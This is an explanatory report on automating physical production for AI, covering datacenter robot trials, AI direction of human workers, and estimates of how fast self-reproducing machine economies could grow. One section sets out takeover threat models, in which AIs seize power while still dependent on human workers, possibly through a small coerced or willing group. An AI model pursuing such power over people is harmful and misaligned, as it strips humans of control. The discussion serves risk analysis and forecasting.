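Connecting a rack is much harder than moving it. For about a year, Meta has tested two two-armed robots on cabling at its Iowa campus, under human supervision. A cabling robot has to find the right port, push the connector in without damaging it, and confirm that the machines at either end can communicate, according to Infobae. In January 2026, Data Center Frontier still listed cabling among the difficult tasks, because a small mistake can cause an outage.

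Commissioning should be easier to automate than cabling in one respect, since much of it consists of issuing commands and reading instruments. But when a test fails, someone has to open a cabinet or climb to a valve to find out why. In Data Center Frontier's account, drilling robots can contribute to commissioning by logging the position and depth of every hole, which engineers can use in their documentation.

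Monitoring a datacenter takes little physical work. Operators already use software to track their equipment and buildings, and patrol robots can add thermal images, leak checks and airflow readings from places without fixed sensors. In Data Center Frontier's roadmap, which starts in January 2026, these robots move into live facilities between early 2027 and early 2028, and robots begin handling equipment with partial autonomy between early 2028 and early 2030. The roadmap is one trade publication's guess, from an article written partly with an AI model, and the handling it forecasts is only "basic".

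Meta has deployed a very simple maintenance machine, a mechanical finger that presses the power buttons of devices such as Mac minis when a person triggers it remotely. In a more demanding trial in Ohio, according to TechRadar, a machine with an arm on a scissor lift reseats components, taking them out and pushing them back in to restore the contact. Infobae describes wheeled robots with six-jointed arms, made by the engineering company ABB, that place components at Meta's Prometheus campus. Prometheus is also in Ohio, so these may be the same machines.

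The idea of a datacenter without staff is much older than these trials. Data Center Frontier's *Will Robots Usher in the Lights-Out Data Center?* describes years of experiments, including one by the startup TMGcore, whose robot could replace servers inside a tank of cooling liquid. ACS points out that machines have long moved backup tapes without human help. A tape library works because its makers designed the shelves, tapes and robot together. Swapping servers is likewise far harder in older or mixed racks than in racks designed for robots.

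None of these trials covers harder repairs, such as tracing an intermittent electrical fault or mending a pipe that leaks only under pressure. Being able to replace a server is little help with faults in the building's wiring or plumbing.

According to Infobae's account of the original *Wired* report, a Meta employee guessed that automation could replace up to 80% of some people's workload. TechRadar reported that robots could replace 80% of the human roles, and ACS reported that routine tasks fill 80% of many workers' days. These three different claims seem to come from one person's guess. Other workers complained that the robots spend far too long charging their batteries.

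### A milestone that could be judged

"Robots can build and operate datacenters" could be true of the drilling pilot on a generous reading and false for decades on a strict one. A forecaster could use the following version instead. Robots build and operate a datacenter when, at a new site with at least 100 megawatts of computing capacity:

- machines do the work at every stage from clearing the ground to commissioning, and then keep the site running at normal reliability for two years;
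- people do no more than 1% of the hours that a human workforce would need, both in construction and in operation;
- the work takes no more than twice as long as it would take a human crew, and costs no more than twice as much, leaving out the price of parts and materials;
- every hour that a person spends operating or supervising robots counts as human work, wherever that person sits;
- the builders may buy any part or material, including chips, transformers and the robots themselves.

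At a site like Hyperion, this would allow about 225 worker-years of human labour during construction and ten permanent staff. The 1% limit is arbitrary, but a higher one would allow the milestone to be met while robots still couldn't do large parts of the work. For example, if people could do half of all the hours over the first ten years, robots could meet the milestone by doing three quarters of the construction and no maintenance.

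A limit of zero would be a different milestone, and only that one bears directly on whether AI could do without people. If companies keep a person for the last few percent of many jobs, as Lee expects, some sites might reach the 1% limit but none would reach zero. Forecasts for both limits would show how long forecasters expect the last few workers to stay.

Teleoperation has to count as human labour, or a company could pass by moving its technicians to desks in another country. Data Center Frontier already lists remotely operated robots that press buttons and open doors as a near-term use. Such robots are progress in hardware, but a person still has to see and decide. One operator supervising fifty robots at once would count as one worker, so a site with a few operators could still pass.

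The cost limit excludes parts because they cost so much more than labour that including them would make the limit too loose. If labour is 7% of the cost of a site, robots that cost seven times as much as the human crew would raise the total by only about 40%, well within a limit of double the total cost. With parts excluded, the same robots would exceed the limit of twice the crew's cost. The limit also deals with fragile robots. Lee gives the example of a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. A company could hide that problem by buying a new robot every week, but the purchases would soon exceed twice the cost of a human crew. If the company repairs its robots instead, the repairers' hours should count as well.

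Epoch AI offers a baseline for the time limit. It uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track how long large American sites, including xAI's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate, take to reach a gigawatt after construction starts. Each date is the earliest by which Epoch expects the site to have reached a gigawatt, so the baseline may slightly overstate how fast human crews build. The same method would work for sites of 100 megawatts.

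Buying parts creates another loophole. People in a factory could build the datacenter as modules in shipping containers, with racks, pipes and wiring already installed, so that the robots would only have to set them down and connect them. Factory hours should therefore count as construction hours wherever they replace work that crews normally do on site. Deciding what crews normally do on site would take some judgement, and would get harder as human builders also use more modules.

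### What success would show

A site that passed would be strong evidence of general physical skill. Its robots would have dug trenches, lifted transformers, joined pipes, wired cabinets, found leaks and replaced broken parts for two years, including during unplanned faults. Power plants and chip factories need many of the same trades, at least for their buildings and utilities. A robot that can install and repair a chiller at a datacenter can probably do so at a chip factory, where the cooling equipment is similar. Two years of faults would also give developers data to train the next robots.

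How far the skill carries over depends on how much the builders adapted the site to the robots. Data Center Frontier's roadmap ends with facilities that have standard racks, navigation markers for robots and aisles where they can move safely. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* supports this approach for production in general, arguing that production needs dexterity today because people designed every process around workers with hands, and that a robot with a tool bolted to its arm doesn't need fingers.

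Designing datacenters around robots would bring the milestone forward, but it would also make the milestone weaker evidence of what robots can do elsewhere. Epoch AI singles out warehouse picking as the commercial success among handling tasks, and attributes it partly to a stable environment that companies can design around the robot. That success doesn't show that robots can maintain a forty-year-old power plant. Likewise, a datacenter built for robots would suggest only that robots can run new plants designed with similar allowances for them. That could still matter a great deal if AI companies are building most of their power supply from scratch, but it would matter less for existing mines and refineries.

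The stronger objection is that robots could meet this milestone using parts made by people. They could unpack chips that people made in Taiwan and connect them to transformers that people wound by hand. *The AI industrial explosion*, an essay on automating physical production, traces the chips back to fabs and refined silicon. Skill at laying cable is almost no evidence of whether a machine can keep a lithography tool aligned or work out why a batch of wafers has failed.

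In their interview, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Hyperion's construction and permanent workforces total 8,500, less than 0.1% of even ten million. Automating every datacenter would replace more workers, but AI would still depend on miners, chemical workers, transformer makers and fab technicians.

The milestone satisfies one of the three meanings of "AI runs production", because machines would be doing the work at the datacenter stage of the stack. It would also count as adequacy if the sector included only the datacenter site, the only output that counted were running AI systems, and the robots could do without the last 1% of human hours. It would not establish that AI directs the work, though a forecaster who cares about direction could add a condition that AI also does the planning and purchasing. It would not achieve reproduction, because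 a second datacenter would need more chips, transformers and robots from factories that people run.

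## AI directing human workers before robots replace them

AI-directed human labour is physical work done by people who follow detailed instructions from AI. For example, AI could be in charge of building a datacenter before robots can build one, with people doing the digging and wiring. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes this kind of labour as the first of three stages in a rapid expansion of physical production, followed by robot factories that run without people and, eventually, nanotechnology. The paper is a rough research note, and Davidson and Hadshar warn that they are not very confident in its methods and conclusions.

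Davidson and Hadshar put AI direction of human workers first because it needs advances only in AI's cognitive abilities. Robots that can replace manual workers would need better hardware and then years of manufacturing, whereas billions of people can already do physical work. They think companies could in principle adopt AI direction quite quickly, though the pace would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

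### From one worker to a whole project

A worker would wear sensors, perhaps just a phone with a camera and microphone. AI would watch the work and give advice in real time. An apprentice with steady hands could connect cables without knowing the wiring diagram, because AI could tell her to stop if she was about to use the wrong terminal and point out the right one.

AI could also use the recordings to improve the process for an entire factory. If one crew installed pumps in half the usual time, AI could work out why and teach the method to every other crew.

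Finally, AI could coordinate people who never meet. If a transformer were going to arrive at a datacenter four days late, AI could send the electricians to another hall, rebook the crane and ask a supplier to ship the cooling pipes first. This would take good planning and up-to-date reports, but workers wouldn't need to wear head-mounted cameras, and an experienced crew could carry out the new plan without instructions on how to do each task.

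Davidson and Hadshar expect many people to do manual work at this stage, because AI will have made their cognitive work worthless. They are unsure what would happen to wages, since both the demand for manual labour and the number of people offering it would rise. Pay might become more equal, because workers who follow AI's instructions are more interchangeable.

### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could increase physical output about tenfold. They multiply gains of about 2x from more productive individual workers, 3x from better-run firms and 2x from more people in manual work, then round the result of 12 down to ten. This would be a one-time gain, because people can only work so efficiently, and further growth would then depend on robots.

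The first factor comes from differences between workers. Labourers in the United States earn $13 to $26 an hour, and studies of output within firms suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. One of these studies, mostly of manual jobs, found that a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the mean. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 times the mean, and only about one worker in 740 would produce that much. To double output, AI would have to make the average worker more productive than these workers.

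Differences in pay between workers are a poor measure of how much AI instruction could raise output. A labourer in an expensive city may earn twice as much as one in a poor town for digging at the same speed. Differences in output between workers at the same firm are a better measure, but some of them come from strength, stamina and dexterity, which AI can't supply through an earpiece. On an assembly line, even a brilliant worker can't go faster than the line. However, AI might find methods that the best workers don't know. In countries where manual workers have had little training, it could plausibly raise their output by much more than a factor of two.

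For the second factor, Davidson and Hadshar cite research on differences between firms, which implies that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. They use two standard deviations here, rather than three, because AI without advanced robots could not quickly give a firm better equipment. This correction is sensible but rough. A firm may also look productive because it has a good location or can charge high prices, advantages that better management would not give every firm. The first two factors also overlap, since some firms do well because they hire and train good workers.

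The third factor has the least evidence behind it. Davidson and Hadshar say only that a move from cognitive to manual work could "easily" add another 2x. If 40 of every 100 workers have manual jobs now, doubling that number would require 40 of the other 60 to switch. AI Frontiers also describes it as plausible that more people would work in factories during a robotics boom, because rising prices for physical goods would make it profitable to use idle plants.

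But the new workers would need equipment. A second shift can use the same excavators at night, although chip factories and power plants already run around the clock. A standard production function gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose each worker's productivity rises by a factor of *W*, the number of workers rises by a factor of *N*, and better-run firms raise output by a further factor of *F*. If the amount of equipment stays the same, total output rises by a factor of *F* × (*W* × *N*)^0.6. The exponent is an assumption, and it means that doubling the labour raises output by only 52%.

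| Case | Workers' productivity (*W*) | Better-run firms (*F*) | Number of workers (*N*) | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar's factors, simply multiplied | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12x |
| The same factors with no new equipment | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6.9x |
| AI achieves half of each productivity gain | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 3.9x |
| As above, and nobody moves into manual work | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.6x |

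The last three rows are illustrations, but they suggest that a tenfold rise is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle, at least until the extra workers have built more equipment. Even the lowest figure would be an extraordinary change within a few years. Chip production would probably gain less than construction, because chip factories depend heavily on expensive machines that already run day and night.

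### Tests of AI instruction

The estimate assumes that AI can teach ordinary workers to perform like the best ones. Something similar has happened in office work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field study in which a chatbot advised customer support agents during conversations and helped novices work more like top performers. In a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales agents, the AI instead took over part of the job by filtering out uninterested customers. This helped skilled agents most and made less skilled agents slower because they were left with the difficult customers.

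The telemarketing result could be a warning for physical work. If robots take over the easy tasks, people may be left with the ones that unskilled workers find hardest, even with instructions.

*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AI guidance on physical tasks. Twelve university students made tea, sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. They did each task once with only a brief description of the goal, once with written instructions and once with an AI system that watched and guided them through a headset. The order varied between students.

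On first attempts, students succeeded 70% of the time with AI, 29% with written instructions and 20% unaided. But attempts took an average of 187 seconds with AI, 144 with written instructions and 106 unaided. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones and nobody learns from them, students would average 13.5 successes an hour with AI and about seven with written instructions or unaided.

This looks like the doubling that Davidson and Hadshar assume, but the students were beginners. An experienced sandwich maker rarely fails, so the headset might only slow him down. Students who had used AI on their first attempt later succeeded unaided 67% of the time, in 105 seconds, or about 23 successes an hour. Practice explains some of this improvement, since students who started with written instructions later managed about 18 an hour unaided. The AI may therefore be more useful for training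 people than for supervising them all day. The sample is also tiny, since twelve students and four tasks allow at most 48 first attempts across the three conditions.

A later study suggests AI is still bad at timing its guidance. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used 115 recorded sessions of human instructors watching someone's work remotely and giving spoken guidance. They marked the moments when the person needed help and tested whether five AI systems, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, would give the right guidance at about the right time. All five scored below 0.07 out of 1 on guidance the person had not asked for, such as pointing out a mistake, while the human instructors scored above 0.88.

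The comparison favours the humans because Zhao and colleagues used what those same instructors had said to decide which help was necessary. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the AI. Still, the gap is too large for these limitations to explain much of it. Gemini's score on one set of recordings rose from 0.06 to 0.26 when the researchers told it when to speak, and to 0.35 when they also told it what had just happened. Much of the problem is therefore in noticing that a person needs help, but Gemini often failed even when the researchers told it when to speak.

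Having the AI talk constantly is not a solution, because a worker would probably take the earpiece out. A simplified version of the researchers' own system spoke about 15 times a minute and gave more of the necessary guidance on time, but over 60% of what it said was repetition.

The recordings also show that unskilled workers need much more guidance. In sessions where people relied on the instructor, 66% of completed steps required an instruction, compared with 13% in sessions where people had seen the recipe beforehand and could mostly work alone. AI that can coordinate experienced electricians may therefore still be far from able to substitute for their training.

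The tenfold estimate is about the output of paid workers over weeks or months, which neither of these studies measured. They are better evidence of how much live instruction still has to improve than of how much it could eventually add to output.

### Counting the people AI still needs

Self-sufficient AI needs no people at all. In their interview, Cotra and Lee also discuss weaker milestones, defined by how many people a given population of AIs needs and whether those people must be experts or could simply follow AI's directions. Cotra thinks at least one of these will be more directly relevant to policy than full self-sufficiency.

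A forecaster could define the count as the smallest number of people who, directed by AI and using existing machines, could keep a stated number of AIs running and growing. The number of AIs matters because automation could increase it without changing the number of workers. AI Frontiers points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could all do the remaining one. If ten million people sustain today's AIs, that degree of automation would let 500,000 sustain the same number, or ten million sustain 20 times as many.

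Skill should be measured separately, such as by how long AI would take to train a replacement. Ten thousand workers whose jobs anyone could learn in a day constrain AI much less than ten thousand engineers with years of experience on particular machines. The count should also include the people who grow food and provide medical care for these workers, unless machines do that too, because AIs that need the workers also need to keep them alive.

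Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people today is not based on a survey of the supply chain. She asked Lee whether far fewer, such as a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces, might be enough long before full self-sufficiency. Lee agreed that AI could run a society through human workers a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he thought it would take tens of millions of workers. He argued that if a thousand bodies were enough, AI could use fragile robots and replace them as they broke.

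Cotra said she was also imagining millions of robots, with people doing only the remaining odd jobs, as in today's most automated factories. Lee still disagreed, because the last 1% of the work is scattered over so many mines, forests and telephone lines. He didn't know whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

Lee's argument is mostly about distance. Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI production stack has 50,000 sites and each must always have one person on duty. Covering every hour of the week takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so the stack needs 210,000 people, even if each has only ten minutes of real work a day. If one person can travel between 20 sites, the number falls to 10,500. The number of workers could therefore stay high after robots have taken over nearly all the work, depending on how long a mine can wait for a repair.

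Lee and Cotra were partly counting different things. Lee was thinking of a modern civilisation with its huge variety of products, while Cotra was asking what would sustain a population of AIs. The AIs could do without most consumer goods and might close remote mines if a few large ones supplied enough material. Lee's figure of tens of millions therefore seems high for a small AI population, though any supply chain like today's would probably need more than a thousand.

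### What dependence on people means for AI takeover

Cotra argues that AIs that are not yet self-sufficient would destroy themselves by killing everyone, so those that want to survive, or need to survive to achieve their goals, have a reason to keep people alive. This dependence doesn't protect people from AIs that don't care whether they survive, or that wrongly believe they can manage alone. It also gives AIs no reason to keep alive people whose work they don't need.

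Cotra also thinks that depending on human workers would not necessarily stop AIs from taking power. Human rulers have always depended on other people to grow food and fight wars, though this gave their subjects some influence. AI Frontiers argues that governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has supported political accountability. By the same reasoning, AIs that needed tens of millions of workers would be vulnerable to those workers refusing to cooperate.

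The workers' influence would depend on how easily AI could replace them. A single engineer whose skills take ten years to learn could cause serious trouble by stopping work, while unskilled workers could do so only through a large strike, if at all. AI direction reduces how much each worker has to know, so it could weaken workers' position even if AI still needs the same number of them.

Cotra says it makes a real difference for understanding takeover risk whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group who were coerced or willingly sided with the AIs might be enough. She argues in Planned Obsolescence that developers should put alignment and control measures in place before AI is obviously self-sufficient.

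AIs that held power in this way would be running production even if people still laid every cable, and so would AI that a company had legitimately put in charge of its building sites and suppliers. AI gives live guidance poorly in 2026, so it will probably start by writing plans and schedules for skilled crews, and directing unskilled workers through earpieces may come much later. Either kind of direction could come well before robots can build and operate a datacenter, so a forecaster who treats that milestone as the start of AI-run production is likely to date the start too late.

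## Growth once machines can make more machines

Using AI to direct human workers might raise physical output tenfold, but only once, because factories can't make more workers. If machines, including robots, could do all the work of making more machines, each new machine would help produce the next.

A closed production loop is a set of machines that can make every machine in the set without human labour. "Closed" refers only to labour, since the loop still needs ore, sunlight and land from outside. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that individual robots will copy themselves. They expect many kinds of machine, spread over many factories, to make parts for one another and reproduce only as a group. They use the term "industrial explosion" for the accelerating growth that might result.

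### Why the workforce sets the pace today

The argument that a closed loop would change growth runs as follows:

1. Producing goods takes both capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure) and labour.
2. Investment can increase capital quickly, but the human workforce grows slowly.
3. Extra capital therefore adds less and less to output, because there are too few people to use it.
4. If machines supply the labour, factories can produce both capital and labour.
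5. Output can then grow as fast as the stock of machines can reproduce.

In a standard production function where capital has an exponent of 0.4, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by only 32%. The next doubling raises it by another 32% but requires adding twice as many machines. If machines also supply the labour, and that labour doubles along with the other machines, output doubles too, and the next doubling is no harder.

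Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* adds that a larger economy produces more new ideas. Doubling capital, labour and research together should therefore more than double output, so growth should accelerate. Epoch AI considers this strong but not conclusive evidence, because bottlenecks other than labour may also hold back growth today.

The fourth step is the weakest because it requires machines that can do all the labour and leaves out inputs that no factory can produce, such as land and copper ore.

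### A formula for the doubling time

If machines supply all the labour, output depends only on capital:

output = *A* × *K*

*K* is the value of the capital stock, and *A* is the value of the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year. If *s* is the share of output that goes into new capital and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year, then:

growth = *sA* − *d*

doubling time = ln 2 / growth

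Growth here is a continuous annual rate, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value added (sales minus purchases from other firms) in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so *A* is 0.48. Suppose 10% of the capital wears out each year. If all output becomes new capital, the stock grows at 38% a year and doubles in about 1.8 years. If half does, it grows at 14% and doubles in about 4.9 years. If a quarter does, doubling takes 34 years, and below about 21% the stock shrinks.

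A closed loop can also shrink. If *A* is smaller than *d*, growth is negative even if all output becomes new capital.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots and other machines would double at first, with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. Their first method uses the manufacturing figures above. The formula they print divides value added by capital when it should divide capital by value added, and it has "bn" where both amounts should be in trillions. The corrected calculation gives 2.1 years, the time the capital would take to produce its own value. They lower this to a year or less, mainly because they think very capable AI could make the same equipment two to four times as productive.

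The manufacturing figures cover every factory in the United States, including those that make goods such as biscuits and medicines, which can't be used to build more factories. The average could therefore be too high or too low for the factories that matter here, those that make machines.

The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot's work would be worth six times as much, because it could work day and night and be twice as productive as the average person. At a cost of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months. This formula is also inverted, and should divide the robot's cost by the value of its yearly work.

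The estimated time lengthens to between one and two years because a rapidly growing robot industry would have to build new factories, and building quickly costs more. It then returns to about a year or less because AI would replace expensive human engineers and managers. This method is rightly given less weight than the first, since a worker's wage depends on having tools and materials to work with. If robots multiplied faster than lathes and trucks, the next robot's work would be worth far less than $240,000 a year.

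Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time "on the order of a year" in their main text, but "on the order of a few years" at the end of their appendix. Over ten years, a stock of machines would grow about 1,000-fold if it doubled every year and about tenfold if it doubled every three years.

They also expect growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper to make. Across the American economy, costs have halved with every three doublings of production, and they guess that robot costs would halve with every one to five. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and infinitely many would fit within six years. That is impossible in practice, so they look to biology for a limit. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so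 they suggest that the shortest doubling time for robots would be days or weeks.

Learning curves may not continue long enough to cut the doubling time from a year to a week. At this pace, that would take about 17 doublings, which multiply the stock by more than 100,000. Such growth is conceivable for humanoid robots, because people have made fewer than 100,000 of them, but not for all physical capital. The world uses about 18 trillion watts, and 100,000 times as much would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories and infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and hold them back.

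### Binder's input-output calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), replaces the manufacturing average with data on what each industry needs from every other. He describes the method in *The AI industrial explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, and summarises the results in his essay for AI Frontiers.

He starts from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record how much each of 398 industries buys from the others for every dollar of its output. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore, coal and electricity. He adds data on each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out, and includes roads, water systems and public power plants.

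He then has each industry replace its workers by buying computing for mental work and robot bodies for physical work. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it runs almost nonstop. An eight-chip server costs $425,000, including its share of the datacenter, and replaces about 130 people. The figure of 130 relies on an estimate that a quadrillion calculations a second could match a human brain, though the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

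Finally, he solves for the mix of industries that grows fastest when every industry grows at the same rate and nobody consumes anything. In the first half of the twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find such a rate.

In a hypothetical economy with two industries, a machinery factory contains $50 of machinery and uses $50 of steel a year to make $100 of machinery. Making that steel takes another $75 of machinery in a steelworks, so the economy needs $125 of machinery to make $100 more each year. If $12.50 wears out each year, the stock grows by $87.50, or 70% a year, and doubles in about a year. With twice as many steelworks for each machinery factory, the economy would grow more slowly, because half the steelworks would stand idle.

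Binder's full calculation has 400 industries, including robots and computing. In the mix of industries that grows fastest, machinery is 17% of output, compared with 1% in the American economy today, and construction is 20%, compared with 5%. Robots are only 1.4% and datacenters 0.5%. The table gives doubling times in years, calculated from his growth rates. Each row adds a cost to the row above. "Round the clock" is the most that plants could produce in an emergency, with realistic pauses for maintenance, and "no pauses" is a theoretical limit.

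| Assumption added | Today's operating hours | Round the clock | No pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fuel cost more | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New capital takes time to install | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder's headline claim that output could double roughly every year fairly summarizes the first four rows. That rate applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries and consumes nothing. Elsewhere in the series, he estimates that getting from today's economy to that mix would take several years.

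Results are similar for other countries. For 16 of the 18 rich countries that Binder examined, the doubling time with free labour ranges from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 years in Germany. He excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because their figures are unreliable.

The result is more sensitive to the cost of machine labour than he suggests in AI Frontiers, where he writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. In Part 1 of *The AI industrial explosion*, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the round-the-clock doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. This lowers the growth rate by about 40%, though growth is still extraordinary.

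At $425,000 for 130 workers, the computing hardware costs about $3,300 per worker replaced. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing as estimated, the hardware would cost $3.3 million per worker. Binder, posting as djbinder, accepts that this could slow growth considerably but expects computing costs to keep falling.

Commenters on *The AI industrial explosion* also worried that chip production would be hard to double every year because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital and that a larger industry can make up for long waits. Their small share of capital is weak evidence, because a shortage of a cheap component can stop production as easily as a shortage of an expensive one. He also admitted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of his data. One commenter suggested that older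 kinds of chip might be much easier to scale up than the most advanced ones, but this would help only if AI could run on them efficiently.

Binder's result agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two are not fully independent, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their factory method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his drafts.

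### Construction delays

A machine adds nothing to output until someone installs it. A year's delay costs a few percent in interest in today's economy, but half of what the capital could have become in an economy that doubles every year.

Part 3 of *The AI industrial explosion* has a simple model of this effect. If each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, and each new unit takes *T* years to start working, capital grows at the rate *g* that satisfies *g* = *a* × *e*^(−*gT*). The table gives doubling times in years for two illustrative values of *a*, ignoring wear.

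| Delay before capital works | *a* = 0.8 | *a* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Six months | 1.17 | 0.71 |
| Two years | 1.84 | 1.28 |

Making capital twice as productive halves the doubling time if there is no construction delay, but cuts it by only 30% if construction takes two years. Further productivity gains help less and less unless construction also gets faster.

Binder estimates that capital is idle for about half the construction time on average, because the last materials arrive just before a factory opens. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months. Tesla's example suggests that machinery factories could also be built quickly, but chip factories need a long period of adjustment after construction, which Part 3 includes as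 a separate delay.

Delays as long as today's building times would slow an industrial explosion but not prevent it. With an effective delay of one year for buildings and six months for equipment, Binder's round-the-clock economy would still double in about 1.3 years.

### Raw materials and energy

Rapid growth would force mines to use deposits with less metal in the ore. Halving the metal content means processing twice as much rock, so Binder assumes this doubles the equipment needed per tonne of metal. Copper is the most constrained bulk metal. An economy ten times as large would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper, but only 1.4 times as much per tonne of iron. Mining is such a small part of the economy that these increases barely change the growth rate, and aluminium could replace copper in most wiring.

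His estimates for metals stop at an economy ten times today's size. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach that size in about 3.3 years. There is much less evidence for fast growth well beyond it.

Oil would run short sooner. About 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable. Binder estimates that doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that growing it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

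Running everything on electricity would avoid both problems but slow growth. At the prices expected in 2030, a round-the-clock economy would double in about 1.4 years on nuclear power, or 1.5 years on solar power with four hours of battery storage, before allowing for construction delays and consumption. A commenter objected that four hours is not nearly enough for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed. The doubling time of 1.0 years in the third row of his summary table therefore seems too optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. In AI Frontiers, he puts the doubling time of such an economy closer to two years than one.

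Part 4 of *The AI industrial explosion* discusses whether better technology could remove this limit. A power source can't reproduce faster than it generates the energy needed to build it. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate that energy, partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. An economy that doubles every few months gains little from such durability, since a panel's first year of output matters far more than its last.

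Binder designs a solar power system with thin plastic panels that would last one year, iron-based batteries, and 1,000-kilometre power lines. He estimates that the system could generate the energy used to build it in about ten days and double in about 16 days, counting the factories that make it and the time to build them. Other versions could take from about nine days to about a month to double.

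This is a design on paper, and Binder used an AI model to work out many of its details. The panels need a kind of solar cell that nobody has yet produced at large scale, and the battery's catalyst has only worked for hundreds of hours in tests, far short of a year. The first version would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium by the time it reached around 100 trillion watts, less than six times the world's current use. However, seawater contains more iodine, and other cells might not need caesium.

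Even if the system worked, it would not make the whole economy double in weeks. In Binder's model, free energy would only cut the doubling time from about seven months to between five and six, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks vehicles, robots and chips might be harder still because their supply chains are longer.

### Better use of existing methods

The doubling time of seven months is shorter than in Part 1 of *The AI industrial explosion* because the estimate leaves out things that only human workers need, such as offices and payroll departments. Part 3 considers several savings like this that require no new technology, and Binder trusts this one most. With short construction delays, it gives a doubling time of about nine months.

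The other three savings are less certain. AI might bring ordinary factories closer to the best ones. Firms could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. They could also use more labour and less machinery, since he estimates that machine labour would cost roughly 8% of a human wage. All four savings together give a doubling time of about six and a half months.

As further support, Binder points out that American industry used fewer machines per unit of output in 1947 than in 2017, because firms have since spent heavily on labour-saving equipment. If robots made labour cheap again, some of the old methods would suit rapid growth better than today's. In his model, the growth rate that American production methods could support with free labour has more than halved since 1947.

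Binder lets the model choose among methods used in five different years between 1947 and 2017 and adds most of the other savings, which gives a central range of four to eight months for the doubling time. This range is less secure than the estimate of about a year because he did not recalculate the cost of scarce materials for the new mix of methods. Old and new factories are also difficult to compare because their products differ. A modern buyer may not want the steel that a 1947 mill could make, and Binder excludes many products because they have changed too much.

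### Who would want so many machines

A reader of *The AI industrial explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. The reader argued that if people control the economy, production can't grow faster than their desire for more things.

Consumers could keep demand growing for some time. In AI Frontiers, Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. He also calculates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take about five and a half years.

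His 20 months is far shorter than the 4.9 years that the simple formula gives for half reinvestment. Much of the gap comes from his faster-growing mix of industries. Some of it probably arises because the formula counts replacing worn-out machines as reinvestment, while his figure appears to halve only the output left after replacement. If people consumed half of that remaining output in the manufacturing example, the doubling time would be 3.6 years.

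The case for growth beyond consumer demand rests on competition. Suppose two countries with equally large economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have about twice the other's output after two years. Rival governments might therefore keep building even if their citizens had all they wanted. Commenters made the same point about arms races, which have no natural limit.

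This argument counters the claim that demand must run out, but it relies on a prediction about governments and owners instead of consumers. Some of them might agree to stop expanding, and others might have no use for a thousand times more steel. The growth rate also depends on who has money to spend. If most people lost their wages, the owners of the machines would decide how much to consume and how much to reinvest.

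### Regulation

Forethought introduces a podcast with Binder by describing annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". This can mislead, because his tables reflect the rules American firms followed in 2017, when the economy was growing by a few percent a year. They don't show what would happen if the same authorities had to approve twice as many mines and power plants every year. In Part 3, he assumes that regulatory delays disappear.

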